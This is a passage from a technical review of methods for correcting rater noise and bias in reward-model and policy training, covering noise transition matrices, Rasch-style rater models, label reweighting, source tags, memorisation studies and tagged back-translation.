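Errors can depend on features of a response other than its length, which is the basis of a wider objection to transition matrices. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, argue that estimates of the matrix are too fragile for reward models, because raters disagree more on some prompts than on others. They flipped labels in three public feedback datasets, trained reward models on the result and tested them on clean labels, using R², the share of variation in the clean labels that the model explains. Forward correction raised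 R² only slightly, from 0.087 to 0.116 on HelpSteer, from 0.395 to 0.409 on UltraFeedback and from 0.642 to 0.668 on PKU-SafeRLHF. A correction method called CSGN, which lets noise vary between examples, reached 0.222 on HelpSteer, so the results are stronger evidence against a single matrix than against correction in general.

An overlapping team soon returned to correction with a flip rate for each response. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, work with ratings of single responses, such as likes, instead of comparisons. They note that labels alone generally cannot determine response-level flip rates, and so they set aside 5% of the training data as clean labels. A small network predicts two flip rates for each response. The developer uses these to convert the noisy labels into estimates of the true ones, then adjusts the network until similar responses have similar labels in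 the converted and clean sets. The reward model then trains with the backward correction. The table gives R² on clean test labels:

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One flip rate for all, backward correction | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Flip rates per response, forward correction | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Flip rates per response, backward correction | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

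A negative score means the predictions are worse than always predicting the average. Response-level rates account for most of the gain on HelpSteer. The backward correction beat the forward one here, whereas Patrini and colleagues found the reverse. The policy also benefited, with a model trained against the corrected reward scoring 0.794 for safety on HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, compared with 0.665 without correction.

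CleanRM can in principle handle the length example, since its flip rates can depend on length. But its experiments don't show how well it corrects for real raters' tastes, because Pan and colleagues generated the flip rates in them from another reward model's scores. The errors therefore followed a pattern that a similar network could plausibly learn.

### Strict raters and generous raters

Educational testing has its own models of rater error, designed for marks on a scale. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply one of them, the many-facet Rasch model, to ratings of AI-written summaries. It describes the log-odds that a rater gives a mark k instead of the next mark down:

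log-odds = quality of the output − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for mark k.

Suppose an output has a quality of 1 and the difficulty and threshold are both 0. A generous rater with a severity of −0.5 prefers the higher mark 82% of the time, and a strict one with a severity of 1 prefers it 50% of the time. Thresholds also differ between raters, so the model can identify those who avoid the ends of the scale.

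The data came from OpenAI's early work on summarisation. Fifteen trained raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources, most of them AI models, on four seven-point scales. In the raw averages, a conventionally trained model called T5 ranked above the other models. After the adjustment, two models trained with human feedback ranked above all the other models and the human-written summaries.

This is a striking change, but the evidence for it is thin. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the Rasch model separately to the ratings for each of the 19 summarisers, because they could not estimate a version that included the summariser as a further factor. The model therefore estimates each rater's severity separately for each summariser. One of the two winners rose partly because the model estimated that its raters were harsh. Low marks can also mean poor summaries, and one summariser's marks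 are a weak basis for telling which explanation is right. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish present the results as a proof of concept.

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, takes a simpler approach that works on top of an existing reward model. For each rater j, it fits a straight line from the reward model's score to the rater's own:

rating = a_j × reward + b_j.

The slope a_j is large for raters who spread their ratings out, and the offset b_j is high for generous raters. A line fitted to a handful of ratings is unreliable, so PEBS moves each estimate towards the average for all raters. The rater's own estimate gets the weight τ² / (τ² + V), where τ² is how much raters truly vary and V is the uncertainty of the individual estimate. This weight is 20% when V is four times τ² and 80% when V is a quarter of τ².

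Raj tested this on 1,394 people from PRISM, a public dataset that keeps rater identities. Using one line for everyone gave a typical error of 25.52 points when predicting held-out ratings on a 0-to-100 scale. Using a separate line for each person, without the averaging step, reduced the error to 23.73. PEBS reduced it to 23.33, which is 8.58% lower than with one line for everyone. Demographic data were a poor substitute for rater identities. Of six characteristics, only gender had a statistically reliable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets.

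PEBS needs about five ratings from a rater before it beats the common line, and with around three it does worse. It made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters. Raj also tried PEBS on four other base models with a reward model trained to score coherence, and the error fell for two of them and more than doubled for the other two.

Most of the improvement came from the offsets, which alone cut the error by 7.46%. This gain appeared even when Raj shuffled the reward scores to remove their information. PEBS therefore mostly learns that some people give higher marks than others.

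Neither model therefore does much to correct a preference for length. A rater's severity affects both responses in a pair equally, so it cancels out when the rater compares them. PEBS stretches and shifts each rater's scores without changing their order, as long as the slopes are positive. Raj measured the same 68.34% accuracy on pairs with and without PEBS. If the developer switched from a crowdworker's line to an expert's, the same response would come first. Corrected scores can still matter when a developer trains on the size of the scores or averages ratings from people who judged different responses.

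### Giving suspect labels less weight

Some methods estimate how far to trust each label, then reduce its influence or throw it away, instead of trying to reconstruct the true label.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, change the Bradley–Terry formula to P(A beats B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))), where r is a response's reward and β is the rater's "rationality". When β is near 0, the formula gives each response about a 50% chance of winning whatever the rewards are, so the comparison has almost no effect on them. When two responses have equal rewards, a comparison at β = 0.1 pushes the rewards apart a tenth as strongly as it would at β = 1. An AI judge estimates the probability that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and β falls as that probability rises. The judge looks at the chosen response as well as the question,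 so a comparison keeps its full weight when the question clearly invites a bias but the rater avoids it.

The main test used about 29,000 questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, the tendency to rely too heavily on the first piece of information. Each question had a sound answer and a biased one, and simulated raters preferred the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, the model gave the sound answer 42.4% of the time. Training with variable weights raised this to 67.6%, while training with a fixed β of 1 lowered it to about 1.8%. Other fixed values and random weights did no better than β = 1, which fits the idea that the gain came from picking out the right comparisons.

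The result depends heavily on the judge. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 types of bias that the judge spotted more than 85% of the time, but by one point at most for the four types it spotted less than 55% of the time. The simulated raters chose wrongly three times out of four on every kind of question, so their votes gave no sign of which questions they had got right, and that information had to come from the judge. The AI judge is in effect the trusted source, and the experiment gives little evidence of how much human labels would add to its judgments. A judge that shared the raters' bias toward long answers would leave the comparisons affected by that bias at full weight.

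Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, use a committee of models to find bad labels. They call their method Source-Aware Cleaning, but by "source" they mean a cause of unreliability, not the person who gave the label. They ran eight leading reward models on Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. In 7% of pairs, none of the models agreed with the human choice, and in another 19%, only one to three did.

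Three annotators then re-examined 160 of the pairs and explained their choices. Where the whole committee and most of the annotators disagreed with the original label, 64% of the cases were plain mistakes. Other pairs had no right answer because both responses were harmful or irrelevant, but the original raters had to pick one anyway. A confusion matrix can't describe these cases because they have no correct label. Yeh and colleagues designed an automatic cleaning procedure around these causes. With GPT-4 as judge, a model trained on the cleaned data won or tied in 77% of comparisons against one trained on the original data.

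If all the members of a committee learned from feedback that favours long answers, the committee would accept biased labels and flag unbiased ones. GPT-4 could rate the result highly for the same reason.

SelectiveRM, the method that Pan and colleagues propose in place of transition matrices, has a similar weakness. It drops the labels that conflict most with the reward model's predictions for similar responses, and the developer sets the share to drop at roughly the expected error rate. On HelpSteer it reached an R² of 0.308, compared with 0.116 for forward correction. But it relies on true labels being more consistent than false ones, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors could defeat it. For example, a rater who always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, and would also pass the self-consistency checks that *How Humans Help LLMs* recommends for monitoring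 annotators.

When an AI model produces the labels, the developer can also look inside the model for evidence of which labels are correct. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether a weak model's answer is correct, based on the model's internal activations. They fit this trust function on questions with known answers, use it to score the weak model's answers to new questions, and train a stronger model only on the answers with the highest scores.

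On multiple-choice science and common-sense questions, 98% of the weak labels kept as trusted were correct. In one test, the weak model had 1 billion parameters and scored 43.1%, and the student had 13 billion and scored 73.8% before training. Training on randomly chosen weak labels raised the student's score to 74.7%, compared with 80.9% for trusted labels and 81.2% for true labels. Trusted labels did significantly worse than true ones in only two of eight pairings of weak model and student. Filtering with an ordinary reward model was less effective in all eight.

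This is the best result of any method in this section, and it comes from the most favourable conditions. The questions have checkable answers, so the trust function learns from actual correctness instead of another rater's opinion. The function's scores became less reliable when the task changed format, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. A developer who wanted a trust function for essay quality would need essays with trusted ratings, and could use the function only on labels from an AI rater whose activations are accessible.

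## What does a reward model learn when it is told the source of each label?

The error models in the previous section fix in advance which mistakes a rater can make. A tagged reward model instead takes the source as an input, along with the prompt and the response, and training adjusts its scores for that source in whatever way fits the labels. In principle, it could learn that crowdworkers reward length in essays but not in code, even if no one had suspected this.

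Researchers have built many models of this kind, nearly always to predict individual people's preferences more accurately, which is a different goal from removing a bias. Even if a model perfectly predicts a crowdworker's taste for long answers, the developer still has to get an unbiased score out of it.

### Putting the source into the model

The simplest design is to add the source to the input as text. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) put an annotator's ID in front of each example. The reward model for the InternLM2 language models is given a different system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of the input) for each kind of preference data (*InternLM2 Technical Report*, 2024). These prompts identify a domain rather than a rater. They are meant to let one reward model replace several with conflicting standards, so this is not a test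 of bias removal.

*P-GenRM* (2026) gives a language model much more text about each user. The model reads the user's past choices and stated criteria, writes a description of the user and a scoring rubric, and then scores responses against the rubric. The aim is again to match each user's taste.

Instead of a description in words, a model can use a learned embedding for each rater, which is a list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the network. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) uses one embedding for the item, one for the annotator and others for the groups the annotator belongs to. Most of the annotators had labelled only 20 items. The group embeddings pool data from everyone in a group, and the annotator's own embedding captures how that person differs from the group.

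The third design gives each source its own output head, the last layer that turns the network's internal summary of a response into a score. Separate heads need a lot of data when there are many raters, so recent methods build them from shared parts. In LoRe, a 2025 method by Bose and colleagues, user u's reward is

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V w_u,

where e(x, y) is the network's summary of response y to prompt x, V holds a few scoring directions that all users share, and w_u lists how much user u cares about each. If the two directions in the running example were quality and length (in hundreds of words), an expert's weights would be (1, 0) and a crowdworker's (1, 1). Response A is 1 unit better and 200 words shorter, so it leads by 1 under the expert's weights and trails by 1 under the crowdworker's.

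In all three designs, the tag has to change how the model weighs the features of a response. If it only adds a constant to every score from a source, the constant cancels when the model compares two responses. A constant does affect ratings of single items, and Gordon and colleagues note that an offset for each annotator made an earlier toxicity classifier far better at predicting individuals' ratings.

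### Getting one score out

A developer who trusts the experts can score every response under the expert tag. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, derive a bound that shows what can go wrong. They study reward models that receive a context, such as a user profile or a criterion. Let Δ_c be the true score difference between two responses in the right context c, and let D_c be the model's estimate of it. If the developer supplies a context c′ instead, then

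error ≤ |Δ_c − D_c| + |D_c − D_c′|.

The first term is the model's prediction error, which more labels can reduce. The second is the error from supplying the wrong context. With source tags, the model is given the "expert" tag when the right context is an unbiased judge. If the experts add 0.3 units per 100 words, A leads by 0.4 under their tag instead of by 1, so the second term is 0.6 however well the model has learned to imitate experts.

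Averaging over raters is the usual choice when no source has special standing. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) build an average into the model by splitting each user's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, w_u = w + d_u, and penalising large deviations. Setting every d_u to zero leaves one reward model that needs no tag. But the shared part also includes any biases the users have in common. If nine users in ten are crowdworkers, the penalty pulls the shared weights towards roughly (1, 0.9), and B scores higher by about 0.8.

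Jury learning lets the developer choose the makeup of a panel, such as six men and six women. The system draws twelve annotators who fit that description, predicts each one's rating and averages the predictions. It repeats this with many new draws and reports the median of the averages. In the running example, a panel of seven experts and five crowdworkers would prefer A, even though experts supplied only a tenth of the labels.

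Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design panels for judging toxic comments. The panels had 2.9 times the share of non-white jurors found in the dataset and 31.5 times the share of non-binary jurors. Using them changed 14% of the classifications. The experiment had no independent standard of toxicity, so it doesn't show whether the changes were corrections. A panel also can't remove a bias that every available juror shares, as *Choose the Right Annotators* points out.

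Finally, developers can remove the tag from a random share of the training examples, so that the model predicts the pool's judgement when it sees no tag. They can then use labels of unknown origin, and the model has a fallback for raters who were not in the training data. Without that fallback, a model that relies on IDs has no basis for predicting a new person's judgements. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) had to adapt existing methods for this reason, and replaced the ID with an embedding of a persona drawn from the person's history. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) instead infers a user's reward from a set of that user's past comparisons.

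Randomly removing tags also gives the developer an easy test. If the model predicts held-out labels equally well with and without their tags, it has learned nothing from the tags. But training on untagged examples rewards the model for guessing the source from the text, which can make the tag less effective, as described below.

### When does a tag improve predictions?

Tags help when sources differ and the model has enough labels to learn how they differ. In Geva and colleagues' experiments, adding each annotator's ID raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. A gain of 1.7 points on a third dataset could have been chance. These annotators had written the examples, so their IDs gave the model information about how they write rather than how they judge.

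Gordon and colleagues modeled individual annotators, using 107,620 comments that were each rated from 0 to 4 by five of 17,280 annotators. For the jurors that moderators picked, the model's average error was 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. Modeling individuals also reduced error compared with modeling only groups. According to *Choose the Right Annotators*, a version that predicted only the decisions of demographic groups had an average error of 0.81, compared with 0.61 for the full model.

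For language models, much of the evidence comes from two public datasets that record who made each judgement. In PRISM, about 1,400 people chatted with 21 language models. The first message in a conversation got up to four responses, usually from different models. The person scored each response from 1 to 100, and the model with the highest score continued the conversation. In Community Alignment, users picked the best of four responses at every turn. All four came from one model, which the researchers sampled in a way that made its answers more varied.

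*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (Rezk, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared personalised reward models with an ordinary shared one. On TLDR, a summarisation dataset where raters had one of two opposing style preferences, the two best personalised models predicted choices with 87.0% and 82.6% accuracy, against 73.7% for the shared model. On PRISM, the shared model reached 77.9%, against 74.3% for the best personalised model. The ten TLDR raters used for training each supplied about 2,100 labels, compared with about 22 per PRISM user.

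The PRISM result may not be due only to a lack of data, though that is the obvious explanation. Eldagla and colleagues used data from 200 people in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The shared part of their model was 3 percentage points more accurate than the ready-made reward model they started from, but adding the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Even users with more than 250 comparisons did not benefit, and for new users with only five, fitting a deviation made predictions about 1.2 points worse.

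The method could find personal differences when they existed. On simulated users with opposing tastes, a single shared direction was right 52% of the time, while each user's own direction was right 91% of the time. When the researchers planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. They acknowledge that real users may have weaker preferences, or preferences of another form, that the method missed. LoRe did worse than the ready-made model on the same data because it memorised its training pairs, getting 99.5% of them right but only 61% of new ones. Neither this team nor Rezk's could reproduce LoRe's published accuracies, and LoRe's developers told Eldagla and colleagues that a preprocessing bug had affected those figures.

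These results fit Raj's finding that PRISM users differ mainly in how generously they mark, which makes no difference to comparisons.

Source tags could still be useful for preference data, though none of these experiments tested whether they remove bias. A tag such as "crowdworker" covers thousands of labels, so it is more like a TLDR rater than a PRISM user. The PRISM and Community Alignment results mainly count against schemes that tag every individual and rely on the model to infer who is biased.

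### Getting the model to use the tag

A reward model can also ignore a tag that matters. Pitis and colleagues found that existing models only partly took added context into account. In the only earlier dataset of this kind, preferences with context mostly matched preferences without it, so a model could do well on that dataset without using the context.

The researchers therefore built a dataset of over 20,000 examples in which the context always determines which response is better. Each prompt and pair of responses appears twice, and the second context reverses the preference. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. Under one context the better essay includes verified nutritional facts, and under the other it considers the effect on the food industry. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on such data used context better than GPT-4 Turbo and the much larger Llama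 3 70B on the datasets they tested. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the examples. The researchers deliberately made the right answer easy to see once the context was known, so real disagreements between raters would be harder to learn.

The same design should help with source tags. Experts and crowdworkers agree on most pairs, so the model loses little by ignoring the source. The tag helps only on pairs where the sources disagree, such as a good short answer against a padded one. A developer could have both sources judge more of those pairs, or give them extra weight in training. Pitis and colleagues measured how well models predict preferences in a given context, which is closer to how a tag would be used at deployment than predicting an individual's preferences is. They did not test whether a context could remove a rater's bias.

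### When the text gives the source away

A tag works only if the model associates a source's labeling habits with the tag. If the text also reveals the source, the model can associate those habits with the text instead.

Geva and colleagues tested whether a model could recognise annotators without their IDs. They trained one to name who wrote an example, choosing among the five most productive annotators and "other". On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, its F1 scores for these five were between 0.76 and 0.91 (F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1). On MNLI, where 380 people wrote the examples, the scores stayed below 0.5. Models also relied on annotators' habits. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by up to 23 points when the test questions came from annotators missing from the training data. This wasn't only because the questions were harder, since moving a few of a person's examples into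 the training set raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points for the most productive annotators on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA.

Someone who only picks the better response leaves much less information about themselves in the data than someone who writes questions. But users who rate a chatbot's answers usually wrote the prompts too.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for this kind of learning in reward models that had no source tags. They used 57,900 response pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from the English part of Community Alignment, which came from about 770 users in India and the United States. Their measure, counterfactual memorisation, compares what a model does with a pair it has seen and a pair it hasn't:

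1. Train the same reward model, with 1 billion parameters, on 25 different subsets of the data. Each user's pairs are in 20 of the subsets and missing from the other five.
2. For each pair, average the probability that the 20 models trained on it give to the user's actual choice.
3. Do the same for the five models that were not trained on it.
4. Subtract the second average from the first.

A pair with averages of 0.9 and 0.3 scores 0.6, which means the models got it right mainly because they had seen it. A pair with 0.9 and 0.9 and a pair with 0.3 and 0.3 both score 0, so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately. They then looked for properties of the pairs that predicted these numbers, using 84 features of each response, such as length, politeness and sycophancy, and the datasets' records of users and models. Of those records, the reward models had received only how strongly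 each PRISM user preferred one response, which entered the training objective. The features and records together explained 33% to 63% of the variation, depending on the dataset and the measure.

In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each response. The reward models had learned to recognise the styles of the 21 models and scored some of them higher, broadly the ones people also preferred. When a user had rejected a response from one of these higher-scoring models, the reward models often got the pair wrong unless they had trained on it.

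Length followed a similar pattern. On unseen pairs, the reward models strongly favoured longer and more complex answers, and they could fit the cases where users chose the shorter answer only by memorising them. They also favoured compliance over refusal and memorised cases where the user chose a refusal. A developer who checks only how well a reward model fits its training data would miss much of this, because the memorised exceptions hide the rule the model applies to new prompts.

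In Community Alignment, user records were the second most important group of predictors of memorisation. The effect came mainly from people with at most a secondary education. The models predicted these users' choices much worse when those choices were not in the training data. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these users did not differ from the others in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed. Almost all the users with at most a secondary education had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to bring in more people with less education. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorised this trait through the users' prompts and preferences.

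The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the evidence about writing style. The subsets left out particular users, so the training data still contained most of the second wave. A model that had learned to recognise the wave as a group and predict its tastes should have done reasonably well on the missing members. The models would also predict these users' choices poorly if those choices were more erratic or more individual than other people's and the models had memorised them one by one. Verhoeven and colleagues describe their results as associations rather than causes, and the estimates are noisy because there were only five models per missing pair. A smaller run with a 3-billion-parameter model gave much the same pattern.

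Still, the results on model identity, together with Geva's, show that networks pick up information about where text came from without being given it, so tagging every example correctly may not be enough. Suppose experts judge carefully written prompts and crowdworkers judge prompts full of typos. The model fits the labels equally well whether it links the preference for length to the crowd tag, to the typos or to both. If it links half the length bonus to each, switching a prompt with typos from the crowd tag to the expert tag removes only half of the bonus. The score difference between A and B then moves from −1 to 0 instead of to +1.

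This is the overlap problem that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar demonstrated with types of prompt, but differences in style are harder to spot. A developer can check that both sources judged essays and code and still miss a difference in spelling or tone. To look for such differences, the developer can repeat Geva's recognition test by training a classifier to guess the source of each label from the prompt and responses. If the classifier can't beat chance, the reward model probably can't take this shortcut either. Where possible, developers can assign prompts to raters at random so that the text doesn't predict the source.

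Verhoeven and colleagues' models had no tags, so nobody knows how often a reward model would rely on traces of style in the text when a tag gives the same information. An explicit tag is easier to learn from, which should make the model more likely to use it. Randomly removing tags in training would work against this, because the model would need the traces whenever the tag was missing.

### Does better prediction lead to better behaviour?

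Even if the tag works and the reward model predicts each source well, the policy may not improve. Rezk and colleagues tested this for personalised models. They argue that training a separate policy for every user costs too much, so they steered one policy as it generated text. At each step, their system takes the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) and adds the reward model's score for each to the policy's own. RLHF usually trains the policy on the reward instead.

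They first checked whether the combined score ranked a user's preferred response above the rejected one. On TLDR, the reward models' accuracy only weakly predicted how often it did, with rank correlations between 0.08 and 0.31 (1 would mean that both measures put the models in the same order). On PRISM, the method that ranked responses best during steering had a reward model almost ten percentage points less accurate than the shared reward model.

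They then built a test with a known right answer. The policy wrote a title for a researcher's abstract and was scored on word overlap with the title the researcher had used. At the largest policy size, 7 billion parameters, the best steering methods all scored between 45.9 and 46.0, although the accuracy of their reward models differed by 20 points. Showing the policy a few of the researcher's earlier abstracts and titles, with no reward model, gave 48.9. The reward models' own scores were misleading. The ordinary shared model rated its steered titles above unsteered ones 99.9% of the time, but their overlap with the real titles was no better than that of methods with much less accurate reward models.

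The reward models in this test were small, and a title gives raters little room to differ in taste. Some of the gap may also come from the steering method, because scoring half-written text is a different task from ranking finished answers. Still, the result means that a tagged reward model's accuracy on held-out labels is poor evidence about the policy it will produce.

The experiment by Ferrara and colleagues with signed responses supports the same conclusion. Knowing the raters' identities barely changed the policy, although it did improve predictions of their votes. One class of 20 annotators leaned against the race-coded names that most others favoured. A model with a single bias parameter for everyone predicted that class's votes no better than chance, while a model with a parameter for each annotator predicted votes as accurately as one using the true planted biases.

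### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have run the test that would settle whether tagging works for reward models. Researchers would train three reward models from the same starting point: one on all the labels without tags, one on all the labels with tags and given the trusted tag when it scores responses, and one on the trusted labels alone. They would then compare the models on pairs where the crowd's bias conflicts with true quality, and compare the policies trained on each. Discarding the crowd's labels also removes the crowd's bias, so tagging is worthwhile only if it does better than training on the trusted labels alone. Whether it does probably depends on how many trusted labels there are.

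| Work | Compared with and without source information? | Trusted labels alone? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | Yes | No | Accuracy on language tasks |
| Gordon and colleagues | Yes | No | Prediction of annotators' ratings |
| Rezk and colleagues | Yes | No | Prediction of users' choices, and steering |
| Eldagla and colleagues | Yes | No | Prediction of users' choices |
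| Ferrara and colleagues | Yes | No | Removal of a bias from a policy |

A fair test would also include methods that use mixed labels without giving the reward model a source tag. Pan and colleagues' CleanRM needs only a small trusted set. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) trains reward models on preference data from mixed sources, weighting the examples differently. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) estimates each user's attentiveness from their record, then drops careless users' labels before training.

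The test also needs a measure that can detect overcorrection. Ferrara and colleagues compare how accurately a policy's implied preferences match held-out labels on pairs that differ in length and on pairs that don't. A policy that has learned the raters' preference for long answers matches the labels better on pairs that differ in length. With ordinary DPO on a small model, this gap in accuracy was 13 percentage points, and their bias parameters reduced it to between 0 and 2. A rival method designed for length bias removed more of the extra length, but its gap was −4 points, which suggests that the policy had begun to favour short answers. A gap of zero doesn't prove that a method worked, since some long answers are better, but the measure doesn't require trusted labels.

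Their study comes closest of these to the missing comparison, although it corrects a policy directly and has no trusted source. They note that the same bias term could be added to a reward model, and that a small set of judgements from annotators known to be unbiased could determine the level of the shared bias. They leave the second step to future work.

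## Can a policy trained on biased feedback behave as an unbiased rater would want?

If the policy's own prompt includes the source tag, the developer can choose which source the policy is run under. Several experiments suggest that this works when the tag names a better source that appeared in training. The evidence is much weaker when the tag describes a rater better than any in training, but a developer needs this to work if every available rater shares a bias.

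### Why a tag changes what a policy writes

A language model trained on text from several sources has to guess which source it is imitating. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write this as a sum over sources k:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | prompt, k) × P(k | prompt).

Suppose a policy imitates the responses that raters chose in the running example. Without tags, it writes A 31.5% of the time, the pooled rate. If the prompt is written so carefully that its rater seems as likely to be an expert as a crowdworker, the policy writes A 50% of the time. With an "expert" tag, the policy doesn't have to guess who the rater was, and it writes A 73% of the time, the experts' rate.

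An ordinary tag is text like the rest of the input, so later text can still shift the model's guess. Castillo and colleagues therefore built a model that receives its tags through a separate encoder, which the rest of the text cannot alter. The tags use 844 features to describe the content of the upcoming text, not its source. The researchers also spliced training documents together so that the preceding text was a worse guide to what came next, which made the tags more useful for prediction. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model withstood adversarial prompts that defeated prompt-based steering of similar open models.

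### Using the tag of a better source

Machine translation offers an early and unusually complete test. A system that translates English into German learns from sentence pairs produced by human translators, but these pairs are scarce. Back-translation creates more by using a second model to translate real German text into English. The system then trains on the machine-made English paired with the original German. The machine-made English has its own patterns, such as following the German word for word.

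Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019, *Tagged Back-Translation*) put a special token before each machine-made sentence and nothing before the human ones. The token's absence therefore marked the trusted source, and they left it out at deployment. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Language pair | Human pairs only | Mixed, no tag | Mixed, with tag |
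|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 32.8 | 29.2 | 34.1 |
| English–German | 32.1 | 33.1 | 34.8 |
| English–Romanian | 28.3 | 32.6 | 33.0 |

This three-way comparison is missing for reward models, and the tagged mixture did best every time. The tag made the most difference for English–French, which had 41 million human pairs and where adding untagged synthetic data made results worse. It made the least difference for English–Romanian, which had 0.6 million human pairs and where even untagged synthetic data helped a lot. The English–French result is the least certain, because the researchers ran each set-up only once and scored lower than earlier work, and they suspect a flaw in their set-up caused the lower scores.

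Other researchers had already improved back-translation by dropping and shuffling words in the machine-made sentences, and had attributed the improvement to the extra variety. Caswell and colleagues argue that the scrambling worked because it marked which sentences were machine-made. When they scrambled the human sentences too, so that the model could no longer use scrambling to distinguish the two kinds, adding a tag to the machine-made sentences raised the English–German score from 32.1 to 33.5. When they scrambled only the machine-made sentences, adding a tag did not improve the score.

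Running the model with the "synthetic" tag made its output more like the synthetic data. Its score fell by 2.9 points on average, and the share of words copied unchanged from the source rose from 8.9% to 10.7%, close to the 11.4% in the synthetic data. Even without the tag, the model copied more than the 5.9% found in human translations, though a model trained only on human translations might also copy more than people do.

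One of their negative results matters more for rater bias. When the researchers tried forward translation, where the model learns to produce the machine's own output, the tag made no substantial difference and often lowered the score by about 0.2 points. In back-translation, the machine's errors are in the input, and the model learns to produce human text. Learning from biased raters is like forward translation, because the bias affects which outputs the policy learns to produce.

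Later translation work also used tagging. *No Language Left Behind* (2022) compared separate tags for three kinds of lower-quality data with one shared tag and with no tags, and presented the results as further evidence for tagging.

A chatbot experiment gives a more encouraging result for outputs. In *OpenChat*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared online. GPT-4 wrote the answers in about 6,000 of them, and the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the rest. The researchers tagged each conversation with its source by changing the speaker names, for example to "GPT4 User" instead of "GPT3 User". In some versions, they also gave each GPT-4 conversation ten times the weight of a GPT-3.5 one. The table shows how often the resulting models beat older OpenAI models, averaged over three benchmarks.

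| Training data and method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Both sources, tags and weights | 77.3% |
| Both sources, tags only | 74.0% |
| GPT-4 conversations only | 64.5% |
| Both sources, weights only | 60.5% |
| Both sources, no tags or weights | 52.7% |
| GPT-3.5 conversations only | 42.8% |

Tags alone raised the win rate by 21 points and beat training on the trusted source by almost 10. The tagged model did substantially worse when run under the GPT-3.5 tag. But GPT models also judged the answers, and GPT-4 was the judge on two of the three benchmarks. A policy that had learned GPT-4's preferences, including any preference for long answers, would have scored well. Wang and colleagues also tested the model on exam questions, where scores don't depend on a judge's preferences. It scored higher on average than the base model, while every other fine-tuned model they tested scored lower. However,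 Wang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison in the table on those questions.

### Tagging the verdict instead of the source

Some developers label each piece of text with a judgement of its quality. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this from the start of training. They scored every sentence in 3.3 billion tokens of text with an automatic toxicity classifier and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it, then asked the trained model for "good" text. Its text had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary training. They ran similar tests on leaks of personal information and on code that broke a style guide.

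Throwing out the bad documents was the strongest alternative. It did better than tagging on code style but worse on the other two tasks, and it made the model less capable on two of the three. Korbak and colleagues found that early tagging worked better than late tagging. On personal information, where lower scores are better, tagging throughout training scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for tagging only in the last half and 0.0023 for tagging only in the last tenth. An adversary that refined its prompts over ten rounds still got steadily worse text from the tagged models, with no sign of a plateau.

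These results don't show whether the model inherited the classifier's biases, because the same classifier that supplied the tags also scored the output. If the classifier wrongly marked a harmless dialect as toxic, the model would learn to avoid that dialect and get a better score for doing so.

More recent work has taken the method in several directions:

- *Safety Pretraining* (2025) inserts a warning token at random points in unsafe passages. When the model generates text, the developer steers it away from continuations likely to produce that token.
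- *ALIGN* (2026) trains a robot policy with a quality label on every frame of a demonstration, then runs it under the "successful" label.
- *Introspective X Training* uses an AI judge to label documents from "low" to "high" quality. Training a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch this way raised its average over eight benchmarks from 43.1 to 48.7.

*Introspective X Training* tested the ordinary model with the quality prefixes added to its prompts, so the tagged model's gain can't come from the prefixes alone. Prefixes do have an effect of their own. In a later comparison, the ordinary model averaged 46.8 when the available prefixes were short quality labels and 49.6 when they were written critiques. The tagged models scored 53.1 and 55.7, respectively.

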